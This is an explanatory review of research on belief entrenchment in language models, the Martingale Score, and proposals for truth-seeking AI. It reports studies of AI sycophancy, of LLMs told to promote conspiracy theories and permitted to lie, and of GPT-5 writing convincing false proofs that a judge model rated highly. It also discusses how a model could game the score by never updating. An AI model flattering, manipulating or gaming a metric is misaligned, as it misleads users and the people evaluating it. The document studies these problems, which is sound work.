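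The paper's results section also links entrenchment to lower accuracy on paper decisions, but the authors list among their limitations that they did not demonstrate this correlation. They blame noisy labels, citing an experiment in which two NeurIPS committees' decisions on the same papers correlated at only 0.58. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* nevertheless cites academic review as a domain where confirmation bias predicts worse performance. The same post reports no correlation, across system prompts, between accuracy in forecasting and accuracy in academic review, so a link found in one may not hold in the other. r/ChangeMyView, where chain-of-thought scores were highest, has no answer key.

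Updating by Bayes' rule doesn't guarantee good answers either. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian*, published by Apple, found that heuristic updates often beat exact Bayesian ones on the final task. The paper's explanation is that the models' probabilities are inaccurate to begin with, so exact updating carries the error forward.

### Other things that move the slope

A positive score can also come from overcautious first estimates. For example, a model might start at 40% on questions where the answer is yes 20% of the time, and at 60% on questions where it is yes 80% of the time. After thinking, it moves to 20% and 80%. Because its beliefs moved further in the direction they already leaned, its Martingale Score is 2, which is very high. Yet its Brier score improved from 0.20 to 0.16. The model did break the Martingale property, but it would be wrong to call this entrenchment, because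 the cause was first estimates that were too close to 50%.

He and colleagues don't discuss this possibility, but it is hard to dismiss because they found that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average. The correlation with worse forecasts is evidence against it. Both effects may be present in different proportions in different models, and the slope can't separate them. Comparing the accuracy of opening and final beliefs on each question would help.

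The judge's hindsight could also inflate the score. GPT-4o receives the whole chain of reasoning and fills in all the probabilities at once. It is instructed to use only the steps up to each point, but it can already see the conclusion when it records the first belief. Suppose the beliefs on two questions truly started at 50% and ended at 30% and 70%. If knowing the endings shifts the recorded starting beliefs to 48% and 52%, the lower one precedes a fall and the higher one a rise, which produces a positive slope even though the true starting beliefs were identical. The human raters did the task in the same way, so their agreement with GPT-4o doesn't rule out this problem. Asking the judge about each step before showing it the next would rule it out.

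Random error in the measured beliefs has the opposite effect. If the judge happens to put a prior too high, the next reading will probably be lower, and the belief seems to fall back. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, work out the size of the error. For a perfectly rational reasoner, the measured slope tends towards

−σ² / (V + σ²),

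where V is the variance of the true beliefs and σ² that of the measurement error. If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 0.2 and the error one of 0.05, the slope is about −0.06, as large as many scores in the Martingale paper. In a simulation with a rational agent, Akke and colleagues got −0.035 from the original method and almost exactly 0 from a corrected one, which uses the belief one step earlier to filter out the error.

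Noise of this kind would make the positive scores lower than their true values, so it can't explain why they are positive. It could explain why 12 of the 18 debate scores in forecasting fell slightly below zero. But the correction assumes that errors at different steps are independent, which is doubtful when one judge fills in all the steps together.

### Tests on newer models

Akke and colleagues also ran the most direct later test. They gave GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Kimi 2.5, Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.7 a search problem from chemistry or biology, such as finding the best combination of ingredients and temperature for a reaction. In each of ten rounds, the model proposed a batch of experiments and received the results. Another LLM read the model's reasoning and estimated the probability the model assigned to each option being part of the best combination.

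The corrected scores were negative at every step. All five models overreacted to new data, especially in the first update, when beliefs moved about three times as much as they did later. The result was the same when the researchers inferred beliefs from the experiments the models chose, and when they disguised the chemistry as a puzzle about cars and trees.

The two findings are compatible, and Akke and colleagues describe them as complementary. Their models received new measurements every round, while those in the Martingale study had only their own reasoning to add. Both findings may have the same cause. Akke and colleagues attribute the overreaction to "context-stickiness", a tendency to stay close to whatever is already in the model's context. When results fill the context, the model stays close to them. It may do the same with its own earlier reasoning when the context contains nothing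 else, though this is conjecture.

*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) describes how that could happen. In its idealised account, once a model has made a first guess, it is unlikely to write anything that contradicts it, so its confidence rises without new information. But a model that sees its own earlier output doesn't always keep drifting. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) made Llama-3.1-8B answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with its earlier answers in view. They read its probabilities directly from the network, without a judge. The probabilities drifted over about the first five answers, which violates the Martingale property, and then settled.

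Other evidence suggests that reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning are less prone to entrenchment. He and colleagues did not study such training systematically, but the one such model in their main experiments, DeepSeek R1, was significantly more resistant to entrenchment than the rest. *DERELAB* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models withdraw a conclusion when new information undermines it, found significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and reasoning type. Switching on extended thinking in Qwen3-32B suppressed this bias. GPT-5-mini recognised that an update weakened the conclusion 95.4% of the time, but gave the right revised answer only 20.3% of the time.

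Newer models may also make the judge unnecessary. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked LLMs 16 questions about each of 500 cases in medicine, social-science experiments and the deduction game Werewolf. For the most capable models, a single underlying degree of belief predicted most of the answers, and the models' stated probabilities measured it fairly well. Their beliefs also changed meaningfully as they reasoned. Researchers repeating the Martingale study on such models could therefore ask each one for its own prior, which would remove both the mismatch with GPT-4o and the judge's hindsight.

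## Proposals up to 2026 for AI that helps people find the truth

In January 2025, as work on the Martingale Score began, He outlined a project with Qiu as co-founder and Andreea Bobu as advisor. He wanted to train LLMs for truth-seeking instead of thumbs-up ratings, treat records of people changing their opinions as "ground truth" data, and judge a model by how well people perform with its help.

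These proposals are still plans. The csauthors.net bibliography of He's papers, which runs to April 2026, lists no title that suggests a trial with human subjects or a model trained in any of these ways. He has co-mentored two projects at Algoverse, a remote research programme, since July 2025, but they have produced no clear result on the proposals so far.

### Truth-seeking instead of thumbs-up ratings

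The case against ratings is that they can reward agreement. Anthropic's 2026 study of conversations in which people asked Claude for personal guidance found sycophancy in 9% of them, and in 38% of those about spirituality. The study doesn't show that ratings caused this, but the figure for spirituality is worrying because users can hardly check the answers. If a chatbot agrees with someone's mistaken idea of the tax rules, the tax office will eventually correct them, but no institution will correct someone whose chatbot agrees that their dead father is sending them signs.

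Under He's alternative, developers would reward a model for how it handles evidence. Suppose a woman asks whether to invest her savings in her brother's café, then mentions that it has lost money for three years. The reward would depend on whether the model lowers its estimate of the café's chances by a sensible amount, not on whether she likes the answer. Developers can eventually use outcomes to judge what was sensible for forecasts, but somebody has to grade the reasoning on moral questions, and a model could learn to write a balanced-looking paragraph of objections without letting them affect its conclusion.

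Zhonghao He and colleagues accept in the Martingale paper that truth-seeking may not be a single quantity to optimise. They suggest Bayesian updating and coherence among a model's answers as possible targets.

For Bayesian updating, they propose using the Martingale Score as a training objective. The obvious weakness is that a model can get a perfect score of zero by never changing its mind, or by changing its beliefs at random. A model could also settle on its conclusion before writing anything and state it in the first line, which would leave the judge no change to record.

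The authors propose a test that guards against some of this. It involves finding a domain in which training lowers both the Martingale Score and the Brier score, which measures forecasting error. A frozen model would fail because its forecasts wouldn't improve. But r/ChangeMyView has no answer key, so a frozen model would go undetected there. A developer could train a model on forecasts and hope that what it learns carries over to moral and political questions, though the forum post on truth-seeking found very little carry-over between its measures.

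The score may be safer to use as a test than as an optimization target. Zhonghao He and colleagues suggest extending it to sycophancy, to models that follow a group's majority, and to systems that include people, such as recommender systems. A sycophancy test could include a user who states an opinion.

### Changes of opinion as data

People on r/ChangeMyView already mark the replies that changed their view. A reply that persuades someone after forty others failed probably contains something that person hadn't considered. A model trained on such replies would get no reward for telling users what they already think.

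However, a persuasive model also changes opinions. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited 3,996 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an LLM. The researchers told the LLM to argue either for or against the theory, and allowed it to lie. It substantially raised belief when arguing for the theory and substantially lowered it when arguing against, and neither side was consistently more effective. Participants also rated the LLM that promoted the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative. Thumbs-up ratings would therefore have favoured the misleading model, which supports He's complaint about them, but simply recording changed opinions would not have fixed the problem.

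A better record of belief changes might include only those that last after people hear the other side. In the same experiments, Costello and colleagues found that later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations, and that large changes in belief were more common when the LLM argued against the conspiracy. Such a record would therefore probably leave out many of the changes caused by misleading conversations, but it would take longer to collect and would still include false beliefs that nobody corrects. Costello and colleagues also found that telling the model to give only accurate information made it far less effective at promoting conspiracies. This instruction depends on the model already having accurate information, so it is least useful on open questions.

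### Judging a model by the people who use it

The third proposal would replace tests of a model alone with tests of people using it. For example, two groups could forecast the same hundred events, one with an assistant and one without, and the model's result would be the difference between the groups' Brier scores. This would reveal when a model does well alone but people misread its answers. It also avoids the problem with persuasion, because convincing people of something false makes their forecasts less accurate.

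The details of such a benchmark matter. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants were asked difficult questions that they could decline to answer. The researchers made sure the AI's advice was wrong. Having the advice available almost eliminated "I don't know" responses. Participants were right about a third as often as people without AI, yet their confidence nearly doubled. When the researchers rewarded accuracy and penalised errors, participants relied on the AI less and declined more often, though still far less often than people without it.

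A benchmark would detect that loss of accuracy only if it included enough questions that the model gets wrong. To detect the loss of caution, it would also have to ask people how sure they are of their answers and let them decline to answer questions.

Even that benchmark would miss harm that develops slowly. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) argues that systems optimised for immediate helpfulness may undermine the long-term abilities of the people they assist. If so, a student whose work improves every week with the assistant could still do worse in an exam without it. Testing people again later without the AI would address this, but it would make the benchmark slower and more expensive.

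This proposal is also He's best answer to an objection to the goal of truth-seeking AI. The Cosmos Institute, one of his funders, argues in *AI doesn't seek truth, people do* that giving an answer, even a correct one, doesn't make an AI truth-seeking. On this view, people must search for the truth themselves, and do it together, with institutions that make disagreement productive.

In his 2025 technical CV, He describes his main interest as designing "machines that help humans learn and think". His CHIA profile gives his broader goal as AI that enhances human learning, reasoning and moral deliberation. An assistant that developers judge by its users' reasoning would fit the essay's view well enough. The agents in He's second Hamming problem fit it less well, since they do the searching for their users. Somebody still has to make sure that these agents weigh evidence properly, whether or not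 "truth-seeking" is the right word for that. The essay's social point also still applies, because none of the three proposals includes a measure of whether people still argue with one another.

### Trials with real users

In the lock-in paper, Qiu and colleagues call for randomised trials to find out whether the harm occurs, because their analysis of chatbot logs couldn't rule out every other cause of the changes in diversity. They consider AI companies best placed to run the trials, because a company can assign users to different versions of its own chatbot and follow them for a long time.

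For outside researchers, they suggest a browser extension that uses an LLM to alter a chatbot's answers before the user sees them. One group might see the ordinary answers, and another the same answers with the strongest opposing argument added. If the researchers assign people to groups at random and measure their beliefs before and after, a difference between the groups can't be due to the season, the news or the kind of person who likes chatbots.

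An extension of this kind would test only half of the feedback loop, the AI's influence on people, because researchers can't make a company train its next model on what those people write. They could imitate the other half by feeding a summary of the participants' recent opinions back into the altered answers. A company could test the real loop, but the test would take several generations of models, and the company might not want to publish an unwelcome result.

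Qiu and colleagues also propose monitoring lock-in in real use. The measure could track beliefs directly or through a proxy, in one person using one chatbot or across a whole society. They suggest looking for lock-in in science, where authors and reviewers who both use LLMs might together entrench the models' biases. They argue that current alignment methods are unsuitable for countering lock-in because these methods treat human feedback as an oracle that the AI can't influence.

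### Coherence and truth

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, on which He is the third of four authors, is about coherence, the other target that the Martingale paper mentions. Qiu and colleagues try to explain why a model can become more accurate by reworking its own answers.

They call a set of answers coherent if each answer is likely given the others, according to a pretrained model (one that has learned to predict text but hasn't yet gone through preference learning). For answers a₁, a₂ and so on,

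coherence = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

This is the logarithm of the probability of the whole set. To raise it, the method picks one question, generates a new answer given all the other answers, and repeats. A debate between two copies of a model is the same procedure with only two items, the case for a claim and the case against it.

The paper illustrates the idea with sauces. Suppose that 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and fries, and the rest use no mayonnaise on either. The rest choose mustard or something else for the burger and ketchup or something else for the fries, with 17.5% of all people choosing each of the four combinations. The most coherent guess for a stranger's two sauces is mayonnaise on both.

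Guessing mayonnaise for both has the best chance of getting both right, but not the highest expected accuracy. Mustard is right for 35% of burgers and ketchup for 35% of fries, so guessing those gives an average of 0.7 right answers per person, compared with 0.6 for mayonnaise. So even with perfect knowledge of the probabilities, the most coherent set of answers isn't always the most accurate.

The main theorem concerns cases where some of the right answers are known. Many complete sets of answers will fit the known ones, and the method favours coherent sets, which is equivalent to favouring those with a short description. By the paper's formula, if 1,000 answers are known, a set that takes 20 bits to describe has an overall accuracy within about 15 percentage points of its accuracy on those 1,000, with 95% confidence. For a 100-bit set, the margin is about 32 points. The theorem shows that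 the guaranteed minimum accuracy is highest when the model supplying the probabilities is as close as possible to the process that generates the right answers. The authors argue that a pretrained model is the best available choice.

They also explain that this settles little, because a method with the best guarantee can still perform worse than others in typical cases, and they have not compared theirs with the alternatives.

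#### What the experiments found

In one small experiment, GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and, when instructed, wrong but convincing ones. A very small judge model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities when it assessed them directly. But when the researchers measured how well solutions to related problems predicted one another, the honest ones scored higher. The researchers attribute this to the fact that a false proof must avoid true statements that would expose it, and so fits poorly with solutions to related problems. They caution that the signal might not appear in deception that arises naturally or through adversarial training.

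In another experiment, Llama-3.2-1B reworked its answers to 100 school mathematics problems over 40 rounds. In the best setting, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%, and on separate test problems it rose from about 30% to 40%. Some of the gain may reflect ability the model already had, since Meta reports that it scores 44.4% under different test conditions.

Each run's best round averaged 45.9% and came about halfway through. Picking the best of 40 noisy rounds exaggerates that peak, but Qiu and colleagues also warn that too much optimisation for coherence can damage accuracy. They suggest stopping when accuracy starts to decline, but this requires a way to check accuracy, and the method was attractive because it didn't need one.

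A third experiment bears directly on He's case against ratings. The authors found that preference learning made a model's sense of coherence a worse guide to accuracy, and that further training on verifiable reasoning partly reversed this effect. However, they measured accuracy using the ratings of eight models on LMArena, a site where people vote for the answers they prefer, so the experiment can't settle much about whether popularity misleads.

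#### Coherent but false

The authors consider the objection that a conspiracy theory can be very coherent. They reply that a pretrained model has been trained on so much text that most false belief systems contradict some of it and score badly. They add that wrong ideologies have usually failed because of such contradictions, as the moral defence of slavery did when it conflicted with the idea of universal human rights.

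This reply works well for beliefs that conflict with most of the training text, but less well for errors repeated throughout it. For the imaginary chatbot of 1543, trained mostly on church texts, the most coherent astronomy puts the Earth at the centre. Lock-in would create the same problem. If people who learned from earlier models wrote much of the training text, the beliefs they took from those models would be the most coherent with it.

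Coherence can still help when the training text includes evidence against a false claim. A model trained on the claim that searing seals in the juices may also have been trained on reports that seared steaks lose as much weight as unseared ones. Reworking its answers to make them coherent could expose the conflict, though the model might still keep the false claim.

*Distributional Alignment Games for Answer-Level Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a related guarantee for a narrower kind of coherence, giving the same answers to a question however it is worded. Making a model consistent brings it closer to the truth, provided that the true answers are consistent, but the model can still be wrong. Suppose it gives the true answer 50% of the time to one wording and 10% of the time to another. Setting both to 30% cuts the total squared error from 1.06 to 0.98, but the model now answers wrongly 70%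 of the time to either wording.

### "AI Epistemic Risks" and the wider remedies

The June 2026 paper *AI Epistemic Risks*, by Yang and colleagues, places He's concerns in a broader context. Its category of persuasion and manipulation includes deliberate misuse, such as political manipulation and incitement to crime, and unintended harms, such as sycophancy and damage to mental health. Yang and colleagues also argue that cognitive offloading to AI differs in kind from offloading to earlier technologies and risks cognitive decline. For instance, a chatbot can take over judging whether an argument is good, whereas a calculator takes over only arithmetic. The 2026 Google paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* also cites research suggesting that models are starting to affect people's political beliefs, vocabulary and cognitive abilities.

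Some political scientists expect AI to change public opinion durably only in rare cases. Mass persuasion is difficult, and Costello and colleagues suggest this may be partly because people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. They also found that corrections reversed the effect of misleading conversations, which fits the sceptics' view too.

*AI Epistemic Risks* offers a possible answer to this objection, since persuasion is only one of the three mechanisms it describes. An opinion poll would show no change in someone who comes away from a chatbot surer of an old opinion, or who stops checking claims. The objection does count against the part of the lock-in hypothesis in which a whole population converges, because that requires many people's beliefs to change and stay changed.

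Yang and colleagues look for solutions in the design of AI systems, how people interact with them, institutions, and wider incentives. They think AI could be an "unprecedented lever" for improving how people form beliefs, but that this won't happen by default. Zhonghao He's training objectives belong to system design, and his benchmark to both design and interaction. Institutional reform could include the arrangements for productive disagreement that the Cosmos essay recommends. Incentives may be the hardest part, because if users prefer a more flattering rival, a company has a commercial reason to keep training on thumbs-up ratings even if a better objective exists.
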